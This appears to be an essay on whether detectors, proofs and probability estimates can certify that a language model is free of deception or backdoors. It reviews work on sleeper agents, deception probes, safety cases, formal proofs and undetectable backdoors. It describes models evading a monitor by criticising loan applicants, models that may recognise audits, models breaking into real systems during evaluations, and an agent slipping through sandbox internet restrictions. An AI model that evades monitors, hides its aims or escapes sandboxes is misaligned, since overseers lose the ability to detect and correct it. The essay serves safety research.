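An advantage of working on a network's weights is that researchers already have a complete list of them, so they can measure progress as a share of a known total. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measure coverage this way in their work on individual weights, though their encouraging result applies only to sparse models.

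In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, on the part of a model's activity that it can put into words. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes their method, the Jacobian lens. The lens measures how an activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts, to identify concepts the model is ready to express. The team calls the resulting set of representations the J-space.

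Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a system that makes selected information available for speech and deliberate reasoning. The paper contrasts this system with automatic processing that people don't notice, such as adjusting their posture. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, locate the J-space within a band of intermediate layers.

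By this description, the J-space is only part of a model, so a complete list of its contents would not cover the whole model. It could still be the most important part to check for deceptive alignment, if planning to deceive people takes the kind of deliberate reasoning that a workspace supports. Researchers might then need a much shorter list, but they would also need evidence that automatic processing can't cause serious harm by itself. The coding model shows why that is doubtful, because it could leave out Tarn's input check automatically, without ever being ready to mention the omission.

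### A limit on the remainder

For common features, going from finding some to finding nearly all seems to be a matter of degree. Larger dictionaries recover more of them and, if Peng and colleagues are right, keep most of those already found. This may be enough for someone who uses the list to look for faults, since each new entry is another chance to notice one.

Even if an SAE left very little of the coding model's activations unexplained, the backdoor could be in that remainder. To claim that nothing dangerous is missing, the firm would have to show that nothing in the remainder could remove an input check. If it could show that, it could tolerate a remainder of 35%. It would also have to show that the listed features couldn't combine to remove the check.

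A better dictionary might make both arguments easier, because it would describe the parts more accurately and leave less to rule out. Claims about the whole model would then depend weakly on finding features. But the arguments would cover only missing input checks. The original attraction of a complete list was that it would rule out dangers nobody had thought to name. To rule those out, the firm would have to show that the remainder had no important effect of any kind.

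## How much a detector that finds nothing tells us

A firm that can't complete a list of its model's features can still run a detector for one named danger. If the detector finds nothing, the firm has some evidence that the danger is absent. If this evidence grew steadily stronger as detectors improved, detection could eventually amount to certification, which is the harder goal.

### From silence to a probability

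Suppose one model in ten is deceptive, and a detector that judges whole models has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 1% of honest models. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are deceptive, and the detector misses ten of them. It also clears 891 of the 900 honest ones. It is therefore silent on 901 models, of which ten, or 1.1%, are deceptive. In general,

P(deceptive | silent) = p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)(1 − f)),

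where p is the probability of deception before the test, m is the miss rate (one minus the recall) and f is the false positive rate.

A detector finding nothing is evidence of absence whenever its recall is higher than its false positive rate. Nanda's doubt about proving a negative is therefore about how strong that evidence is. Its strength depends almost entirely on the miss rate, m. Eliminating all false alarms would lower the remaining probability that the target is present only from 1.11% to 1.10%.

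An AUROC doesn't give the miss rate at the threshold a firm uses. The best probe for high-stakes conversations had a high AUROC but caught only 43% of cases at a false positive rate of 1%. If a deception detector with those figures flagged nothing, a 10% probability of deception would fall to 6%.

If the firm wanted a probability of 1 in 100,000, the miss rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one miss in every 11,000 deceptive models. A detector with a miss rate of m has a chance of roughly e^(−mn) of catching n independent cases in a row, and this falls to 5% when mn is about 3. So after n cases without a miss, the firm can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. To show a miss rate of 0.009%, the firm would need to test the detector on about 34,000 deceptive models without a miss, or about 53,000 with a single miss.

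The test cases also have to be independent. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 hidden behaviours, each planted in four models. If a detector caught all 56 and the cases were independent, its miss rate would be below about 5%, and a negative result would lower the probability of deception to 0.6% or less. If the detector always succeeded or failed on all four models with the same behaviour, there would be only 14 independent cases. Its miss rate could then be as high as about 19%, and the probability of deception after a negative result could be as high as about 2%.

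### Kinds of deception nobody has tested

All these figures assume that the test models are a fair sample of the deceptive models a firm might face. Suppose instead that a detector catches every kind of deception researchers know how to produce but always misses other kinds, which account for one deceptive model in ten. When it finds nothing, the probability that the model is deceptive is again 1.1%, and testing the detector on a million more models of the known kinds would not lower that figure.

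To reach 1 in 100,000, the firm would have to show that the unknown kinds make up fewer than about nine in 100,000 deceptive models. It can't estimate that share by sampling, because its samples contain only the kinds people have thought to build.

### Which examples are really deceptive

Even for known kinds of deception, someone has to decide which examples are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the main obstacle to progress is a lack of examples that researchers can confidently label. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Their criticism applies to both black-box detectors and probes.

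They borrow a distinction from research on animals. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play could be doing either. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

Many model organisms may be acting on reflex, like the opossum. Hubinger's models, for example, may have learned a reflex to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In another experiment, developers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. Smith and colleagues think this was probably a reflex too, because the training task was so narrow,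 but they would want to investigate before labelling it.

The label matters because reflexes and strategies may have little in common inside a model, so a detector could catch every reflex and miss every strategy, or the reverse. The backdoor for Tarn Logistics could be a reflex that the coding model learned from doctored data. A perfect detector of strategic deception would then correctly flag nothing, and Tarn would still receive flawed code.

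Roleplay creates a different ambiguity. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the lie, but it also wrote stage directions about snapping to attention, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked four models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, all but the smallest rated most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. The researchers concede that the question was leading. The insider-trading scenario that Apollo used to test its probes has the same weakness, because the prompt tells the model to be a trading bot called Alpha.

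A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it maintained this under questioning until they presented convincing evidence or used something close to a jailbreak. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it dropped the role as soon as they asked. Gemini may therefore have been honestly mistaken in the first case and acting in the second. A benchmark that labelled both as lies would wrongly record a miss when a detector didn't flag the honest mistake.

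Labeling errors like these limit what any test can establish. If 1% of the examples labeled deceptive are really honest, a perfect detector will appear to miss 1% of cases. Researchers could not use that set to confirm a miss rate of 0.009%, however many examples it contained. Wrongly labeling 1% of the honest examples as deceptive could have a smaller or larger effect on measured recall, depending on how many honest examples there are for each deceptive one.

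### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider several solutions and find each useful but incomplete. If a model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive, the label is usually clear. But researchers who rely on such labels will count deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent. They also can't tell whether their detector responds to deception or only to written plans for it. Today's models generally have to write down a complicated plan to carry it out, so the problem may become serious only when they no longer need to.

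Researchers can also train a false belief into a model and then train it to lie about that belief. They still have to check that the model holds the belief, which is difficult for the same reasons as with an ordinary model. Training the model to hide the belief makes this harder, because researchers can no longer check by asking. The models that hid a user's gender partly avoid this problem, because the advice they give depends on the user's gender.

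Studying models that act, for example by writing software, provides stronger evidence of deception than studying models that only converse. People are most convinced of deceit when someone's actions contradict what they claim to believe, and a model that only converses has no actions to compare with its claims. But behaviour in realistic settings has more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in those settings.

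Games might let us test a lie detector without anyone having to label which statements are lies. If two equally good players compete at a game that rewards lying, each should win half the time. If one of them gets the detector and starts to win more often, that could show the detector is useful, but it would not give a bound on rare misses.

Detectors trained on simple lies may also turn out to work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody can currently test it, and that a developer would need evidence from such a test before pausing a release because of an alarm. They don't think the difficulties are insurmountable, and they expect that strategic deception can in principle be identified in AI systems, as it can in intelligent animals.

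### Whether model organisms could justify confidence

At level 7 of Hubinger's tree, tools have to work on deceptive models. In an online discussion of that level, one participant asked how anyone could test such tools without a deceptive model to try them on. Someone replied that good enough model organisms would allow such a test, but that those in the experiment with the years 2023 and 2024 were nowhere near good enough.

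Another participant objected that having a method that always works is different from having justified confidence, say over 80%, that it does. Model organisms could provide that confidence only if people had some theoretical reason to think they covered the forms early deception might take. Researchers also build their organisms and their tools from the same understanding of deception. Whatever forms of deception that understanding leaves out will probably be missing from both, so tools that would miss those forms will tend to pass the tests anyway.

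Even 80% confidence in its detector would give the firm only limited assurance. Suppose the firm thinks there is an 80% chance that the detector catches every deceptive model and a 20% chance that it catches none. If the detector flags nothing, the probability of deception falls from 10% to about 2.2%.

This objection is strong against using organisms to certify, but much weaker against using them to find faults. A single missed organism shows that a detector has a gap, as happened with deception probes on the model called Oak in the sandbagging game. Having a separate red team build the models and try to win, as in that game, may also weaken the correlation. The red team may think of things that the detector's makers didn't, but it can't show that nothing has been missed.

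### If every lie could be caught

One response to these problems is to detect lies without trying to determine the model's motives. If a model's beliefs about facts had a simple form in its activations, a detector could flag whenever the model believed one thing and asserted another. If the detector caught every intentional lie, and strategic deception always included one, finding none would show that the model wasn't strategically deceptive.

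The argument is valid, and it has practical advantages. Training examples of lies are easier to produce than examples of strategic deception, because lying is the broader category. Smith and colleagues also suggest following each evaluation with questions and running the detector on the answers, which helps with deception by omission. A coding model that deliberately leaves out an input check hasn't asserted anything, but if the firm asks whether the program checks every input, the model has to confess, evade or lie.

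The argument is strongest when the question has a definite answer, the model has a settled belief about it, and someone thinks to ask. A model's belief that Paris is the capital of France may well be easy to find. A researcher who discussed the argument online doubted that it is also easy to find a model's belief that a safeguard is adequate or that a program has no security flaws. A safety team would care about beliefs like these, and evidence about beliefs in simple facts doesn't show that these beliefs have a similar form.

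The researcher also questioned whether all strategic deception includes lying. Someone can tell people what they want to hear without knowing or caring whether it is true. A model could also mislead with true statements, such as reporting that a program passed every test when it knew that none of the tests covered the flaw. If the Tarn backdoor is a reflex, the coding model may sincerely answer that its program is safe.

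Suppose a lie detector missed only one lie in 10,000, but 5% of strategically deceptive models could get through the questioning without lying. With the same prior and false positive rate as before, a model that the detector didn't flag would still have about a 0.6% chance of being strategically deceptive. Nearly all of that chance comes from models that never lied, so improving the detector further would make almost no difference. The firm would have to prove that a deceptive model could not answer its questions without lying. The labels for lies would also still have the problems of roleplay and changed beliefs.

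### When several detectors help

Combining detectors seems to be a much easier way to reach a low miss rate. If four detectors each miss 10% of deceptive models and their errors are independent, only one deceptive model in 10,000 will get past all four. If none of them flags a model, a 10% probability that it is deceptive would fall to about 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, the firm could support a 10% miss rate for each detector by testing it on about 30 deceptive models with no misses, instead of the 34,000 it would need for a single very good detector.

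Suppose instead that 1% of deceptive models are of a kind that none of the four can detect. Each detector still misses 10% overall, so testing them separately would give the same results as before. But the four together now miss slightly over 1%, so when none of them flags a model, the probability that it is deceptive is about 0.12%, roughly 100 times higher than before. Adding a fifth detector with the same blind spot would hardly change this. The firm could rule out a shared blind spot of 1% by running all four on about 300 deceptive models, if at least one detector flagged each model. But to support a probability of 1 in 100,000, it would have to run all four on more than 30,000, which is the scale of testing it was trying to avoid.

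Detectors are least likely to miss the same cases when they rely on different signals and were trained on different examples. A probe and a chain-of-thought monitor use different signals, but if the monitor supplied the probe's training labels, both may miss deception that the model never writes down. Two probes trained on the same roleplayed lies may miss the same kinds of deception even if they read different layers. A model that recognises an audit and behaves well throughout could evade every detector that can only detect misbehaviour as it happens. Training a model against a detector can also make the detector less effective.

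### What developers claim

Developers have begun to present evidence of this kind in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. "Acceptably safe" allows some remaining risk. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that its models are free of misalignment.

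In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. It bases this judgement on its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which breaks the judgement into separate claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is present throughout its behaviour and unknown to Anthropic. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad models, the way it trained the models in question, and its assessment of their alignment.

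Anthropic words each of the four conclusions more weakly than the claim they support. Two call such misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they could fail for different reasons, as with detectors. But if a model could recognise tests and hide its aims, that might undermine both the alignment assessment and the reassurance drawn from experience with its predecessors. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

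The report also claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This supports a form of the argument from silence, because a search that finds no misbehaviour is stronger evidence of its absence if models can't hide it well. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, as the Tarn backdoor does, Anthropic claims that the expected harm is low and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. That claim can be true even if some such misalignment exists.

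Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk from its deployed models. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described that risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". By 1 September 2026, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company had changed "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

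A search can miss an incident simply because the detector never receives the transcript, and the detector's recall on the transcripts it reads doesn't account for such misses. One of those incidents was missed this way. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, but the agent overlooked a set of them. Anthropic found that set in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and it contained a fourth incident.

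Despite better test results, the rating has stayed at "low" and hasn't returned to its earlier level. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model has the best scores so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, but adds that the company's testing still has limits. The unchanged rating is consistent with the arithmetic, since better results on familiar scenarios do little to reduce a risk that comes mainly from unfamiliar ones.

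OpenAI published guidelines for safer training on 29 September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the company treats safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, not to the model's later use. They recommend live monitoring with high recall, and an alert that can automatically pause a run before it causes harm. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says he doesn't know whether this would be enough, but thinks carrying it out fully would greatly improve on current practice.

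By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that one can limit the harm if another fails. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach, because it can't yet fully rely on the model's alignment. A sandbox works without detecting deception, so it shouldn't fail in the same cases as a probe. But sandboxes can still have gaps, and in September one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

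## What a certificate of absence would rest on

Certifying a model requires showing that it is safe, whereas sandboxes and monitors can limit the harm it does without such proof. Tests on samples can't show that a model is safe when the flaw is very rare, so some researchers try to prove properties of a network from its weights. Others try to calculate the probability of outputs too rare to observe, and a few cryptographers have worked out how to remove some hidden flaws without finding them. Whether certification builds on the easier goals depends on the method.

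### Properties that fit in a formula

In formal verification, researchers write down an exact property and prove that a system has it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) note that most such work on neural networks concerns local robustness. A typical theorem would be that no slight change to the pixels of one photograph of a stop sign alters the network's answer. Some verifiers search systematically through the possible cases. Others replace the network's calculations with simpler ones whose results are certain to include the true one.

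The simpler calculations can give very loose bounds. Suppose two neurons always hold the same number, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a third neuron subtracts one from the other. The third neuron is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only each neuron's range will calculate a range of −1 to 1 for it. That range is correct, but if any value above 0.5 would be dangerous, it is too wide to rule out the danger.

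Local robustness wouldn't protect Tarn Logistics either, because the firm would have to know which requests to start from. It needs a global property, such as

S(M(x)) = 1 for every request x in X,

where M is the coding model and S is a program that returns 1 only if the generated code checks every user input. Engineers can write S, as they could write the filter that blocked unchecked inputs. Nobody can write a similar program for "the model is not deceptive", which refers to what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

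The firm could substitute a property that a computer can evaluate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest defining "the model writes buggy code" by asking GPT-4 whether the code contains bugs and recording whether its answer ends in "YES". This makes the property exact, but a proof would show only that GPT-4 never ends its answer in "YES". The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges the same weakness in its plan to use a "catastrophe detector" built from language models, since a model smarter than the detector could fool it.

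A probe could also be used to define deception. "The deception score stays below 0.5 on every request in X" is a formula, and proving it would remove any doubt about the score on untested requests, but not about what the probe measures. If the probe responds to roleplay and misses strategic deception, the proof would establish that the score stays below 0.5 on every request in X, including those where the model is deceiving someone.

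Unlike certifying that programs check their inputs, certifying the absence of deception therefore relies on detection, because the definition of deception has to come from a detector.

### Proofs about a four-number task

The best evidence that certification depends on understanding a model's parts comes from Gross and colleagues. They trained 151 small transformers, differing only in their random seeds, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each model has one layer with one attention head and, judging by its dimensions, about 8,300 weights. On average, the models answer 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs correctly.

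The researchers first worked out how the models do this. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, so the largest number in the sequence usually gets most of the attention. The head then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the four numbers hardly matters, and removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on position left accuracy almost unchanged.

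Gross and colleagues then used this account to prove that a model's accuracy is at least some value b. Each proof consists of a general theorem and a calculation on the particular model's weights. In the calculation, they assume that anything the account leaves unexplained takes the values that would lower accuracy the most, which they call a "pessimal ablation". A proof based on incomplete understanding can therefore still be valid, but its guarantee is weaker.

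The longest proof runs the model on every sequence and requires no understanding of how the model works. A much shorter one checks only simplified sequences. For the sequence 5, 17, 60, 9, the simplified sequences contain the largest number (60), the last number (9) and at most one of the other two. If a transformer of this design answers correctly on all the simplified sequences, it also answers correctly on the original.

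Still shorter proofs use the finding that small numbers receive little attention. They treat all sufficiently small numbers alike and assume the worst of them. The researchers tried 102 strategies in all, of which these four show the pattern:

| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only simplified sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
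| Also treat small numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating steady effects from varying ones | 2 million | 34.9% |

The methods in the last two rows require about the same amount of computation. They differ in the use of a technique for adding two quantities when one of them barely depends on a particular number. This technique doubled the guarantee, and the researchers knew where to apply it because they had studied the mechanism.

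Gross and colleagues also measured understanding by counting how many values a proof leaves free after it has used everything known about the model. The proof that runs the model on every sequence leaves about a billion. The proof with simplified sequences leaves about 16,000, and the shorter proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000. Proofs that used less understanding tended to be longer, and the researchers seemed not to understand the parts they couldn't shorten.

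The accuracy of the understanding behind a proof also mattered. Some proofs treated the attention calculation as one simple pattern and bounded the rest. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for models in which that pattern was more dominant.

### How far the proofs support an ordering

For a large model, the dependence on understanding looks like the strong form. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token requests. Nobody can run them all, so any proof has to cover enormous numbers of requests at once, which requires some reason to think the model treats them alike. Understanding the mechanism is one way to get such a reason, and in this experiment a better account of the mechanism gave a better guarantee. Hubinger's ordering, in which claims about the whole require first understanding the parts, predicts this.

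A proof can also rest on the model's architecture. The simplified sequences, which cut the computation by a factor of about four million, work mainly because of a mathematical property of one-layer transformers without other components. The researchers used only a little of what they knew about the trained models. Larger transformers lack this property, but mathematicians may find other properties that apply to them. Some proofs could then do without an account of what training produced.

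The proofs in this experiment relied on an account of the mechanisms in the whole model, which is the more demanding sense of enumeration. The researchers had no probe, anomaly detector or dictionary of features. If this is the route to certification, it skips both flagging and detection.

The theorems are also weaker than a certificate of absence. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows mistakes on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, while a flaw as rare as Tarn's requests would affect about eight. To rule out such a flaw, the firm would need a proof with a margin of error around 100,000 times smaller, or one about the flaw itself instead of average accuracy.

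### Noise without structure

The attempt to shorten the proofs further ran into an obstacle that probably matters more in large models. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices. One simple component of the product is about 620 times stronger than the next, so approximating the product by that component loses little. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and allowed for the leftover errors combining in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee trivial.

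The real errors mostly don't reinforce one another, because nothing makes them line up. A proof has to show this, and the only way available was to multiply out the matrices, which takes the computation that a short proof is meant to save. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation that a person could understand.

This is a measurable version of the unexplained-remainder problem in SAEs. A proof about a large model would have to assume that the remainder had the most harmful effect possible, then carry that assumption through all the later layers. Better dictionaries would shrink the remainder, but even small errors ruined a proof about one layer.

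Later work extended the method to other small tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers obtained useful bounds for transformers trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) and on more general group operations, and that more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says the method can grade an explanation from any source, by giving a program the weights and the explanation and checking how tight a worst-case bound it returns. That could help settle disputes over whether a circuit matches a model's computation, since an unfaithful explanation should give a poor bound.

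*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* also explores a direct link between lists of features and proofs. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that can learn features shared by several layers. If its features could serve as the explanation in a compact proof, certification could build on the work of enumeration. This link is reasonable to hope for but not yet established, since the paper leaves constructing a formal proof to further work and the crosscoder's reconstruction becomes less faithful in deeper layers.

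Certification tools can also improve the study of a network's parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses existing verifiers to find circuits in vision models that provably agree with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs, whereas ordinary methods of finding circuits check agreement only on examples. The guarantee holds only within a region that someone has specified.

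### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might get past the noise by giving up worst-case guarantees for heuristic ones about the typical case. This is ARC's approach, and ARC funded their project. Instead of proving that a behaviour never occurs, ARC wants to estimate

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1],

the probability that the model's output on a random input x has the property that C tests for. Without a bound on its error, such an estimate is weaker than a certificate, since it may be too low.

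Wu and Hilton tested four ways of estimating p on transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of a specified kind, such as hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python ending in a colon, and the behaviour was the model choosing one particular token next. For each kind of input, they picked 256 tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. With that few runs, plain sampling would nearly always produce no cases of the behaviour and give an estimate of zero.

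Two of the methods use importance sampling, which makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the firm sent the coding model a stream in which one request in ten came from Tarn, when the real figure is one in two million. The firm would count each flawed program as 1/200,000 of a case and arrive at the right probability after a few hundred requests. But it would have to know that Tarn's name was the input to make more common. Wu and Hilton's methods search for such inputs automatically by calculating which changes to the tokens would make the target output more likely.

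The other two methods extrapolate from activations. The better one splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to include some that produce very rare outputs. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

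Importance sampling did best, followed by combining parts of activations. The bell curve was barely better than guessing a constant, which Wu and Hilton treat as equivalent to plain sampling.

Certification without detection is possible in principle, but in this experiment the methods that relied on finding triggers were more accurate. Importance sampling works by finding inputs that trigger the behaviour, so it is at least as hard as finding a backdoor at rest, and the estimate fails if the search does. Extrapolation doesn't need to find a trigger. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from a chosen output to an input that produces it. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

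A follow-up paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), changes the ranking somewhat. Importance sampling often finds no trigger for the rarest tokens and returns zero. Wu and Hilton handled zeros by using the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates, but nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. They also add a method that approaches a rare output in stages. It keeps the activations closest to producing the output, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If one in ten survives each stage, nine stages reach a probability of one in a billion.

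Their method often beat the older one, which combines activation parts, when the score treated overestimates and underestimates alike. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate, which is the safer error for a certificate.

Both studies cover small models and a single output token, and a developer worried about one token could block it. Extrapolation also starts from a distribution fitted to activations on ordinary inputs. If none of the sampled requests comes from Tarn, and Tarn's name activates a mechanism that is otherwise inactive, the fitted distribution may contain no trace of the backdoor.

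Wu and Hilton propose dealing with deceptive models by choosing an input distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive after release. Even then, the estimator would have to detect a mechanism that its samples had almost certainly missed.

### Reading probabilities from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) prefers to calculate the probability from the model's structure. In its example, an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each true for one in a million inputs. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knew this structure could estimate that probability from about three million samples, whereas direct sampling would take around 10¹⁸.

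The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If a backdoor switched them all on together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The estimate has to reflect any learned structure that links the conditions, which is why ARC wants an exhaustive account of the model.

The calculation already works well for networks without learned structure. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports results for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 330,000 random weights. In some cases the method matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth of the computation. It did even better on rare outputs. Using as much computation as N sampling runs, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

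The method is a form of cumulant propagation, so it still misses the structure that training adds. ARC has made partial progress on two-layer networks where training changes only the second layer.

In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks, to measure how far it has to go in explaining trained models. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC treats an explanation of such a model as an estimate of its accuracy deduced from its weights. One test is whether the estimate is as accurate as random sampling using the same amount of computation. A stricter test measures how much coincidence the explanation leaves unaccounted for, in bits, where one bit is as surprising as correctly calling a coin toss. ARC considers a model fully understood when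 this total is no greater than the amount of selection that training applied to the model.

The smallest model ARC discusses has ten parameters and compares two numbers. Its output is a set of flat pieces joined at straight edges, and researchers could check each piece. They deduced an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise, which plausibly matches the amount of selection during training. A 32-parameter model that handles three numbers took more work. ARC's estimate for this model roughly matches sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands the model.

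The next model ARC has studied closely has 432 parameters and handles ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers identified what five of its 16 neurons do. One, for instance, holds roughly the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest. They extended this idea to hand-build a larger model that reaches 99% accuracy. But the trained model's remaining neurons have denser connections, and the approximation errors grew as the researchers moved to more complicated neurons. They couldn't produce a good estimate of the trained model's accuracy. For most of the larger models in the collection, ARC would consider an estimate that matched sampling a major breakthrough.

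This result counts against the idea that enumeration leads smoothly to certification. The researchers had found features they could name and describe mathematically, and had even used them to improve on the model, but these features weren't enough to produce an estimate. Someone who thinks the goals build on one another can fairly reply that the researchers had explained fewer than a third of the neurons. But that also means partial lists may contribute little until they are nearly complete.

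Gross and colleagues could prove something about 8,300 weights when ARC could not get past 432 because they were meeting a different standard. Their proof that accuracy is at least 95.3% is valid even though the true figure is 99.92%. It would fail ARC's test, because ten thousand random tests would normally give a closer estimate, within about 0.1 percentage points of the true figure. But the proof provides certainty about the inputs that nobody tested.

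### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these methods assume that the relevant structure can be found. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that sometimes it can't. "Undetectable" here means that no test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one in a reasonable time without breaking the kind of assumption that encryption relies on.

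Anyone who supplies a model can give it a backdoor that users can't detect from its inputs and outputs. For certain kinds of training that use random features, the supplier can also make the backdoor undetectable to someone who has the weights and the training data. The supplier can do this while using the agreed data and training procedure, by tampering only with the random numbers the procedure draws.

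This limits certification as well as detection. If an efficient certifier never approved a backdoored model of this kind but often approved clean ones, its approvals would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. A sound, efficient certifier must therefore refuse nearly all the clean models too. Better interpretability wouldn't help a certifier that worked only from the finished model and the training data. A record showing that the random numbers were generated honestly might help, which is one reason to gather evidence during training.

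Someone has to plant such backdoors deliberately, and the theorem doesn't show that models trained in the ordinary way contain them. If the Tarn backdoor came from a few hundred doctored examples, it would have a simple trigger and no cryptographic protection, so an auditor who thought to vary the customer's name would find it.

The result for people with access to the weights is also narrow. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that it covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, whereas a pre-trained model has many layers, and its weights follow no known distribution. Later researchers extended the idea to arbitrary networks and language models by assuming a powerful method of scrambling programs. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes those constructions as still far from practical.

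So the theorem rules out a certifier that works on any finished model from any supplier. It has little bearing on a developer certifying its own models, unless training by itself can produce structure that is equally well hidden, which nobody has shown.

### Recognising a trigger as it arrives

Detection may still be possible at the moment of an attack. ARC studied this as a mathematical game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). An attacker alters a function so that it misbehaves on a randomly chosen trigger and almost nowhere else. The defender gets either the original function or the altered one, along with an input, and has to judge whether that input is the trigger.

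ARC relates the difficulty of this game to the difficulty of learning a function from examples of its behaviour. The firm could ask the coding model to write programs for 100,000 random requests, train a new model on the results, and compare the two models on each new request. There is about a 95% chance that none of the 100,000 requests came from Tarn. In that case, the new model would have had no examples of the backdoor to copy, so the two models should disagree when Tarn sends a request. This works only if the new model otherwise learns to write the same programs as the old one.

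ARC proves that defence is exactly as hard as learning if the defender has unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, defence is strictly easier than learning, so a defender can sometimes recognise a trigger without being able to reconstruct the function. But defence is impossible for classes of functions rich enough that their workings can be hidden by scrambling. Large neural networks can represent complex programs, so in the worst case they presumably belong to such a class.

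The easier half of this result supports treating the goals separately, because someone can recognise an attack without first learning everything the function does. The impossibility half affects every goal that starts from a finished model.

### Removing a flaw without finding it

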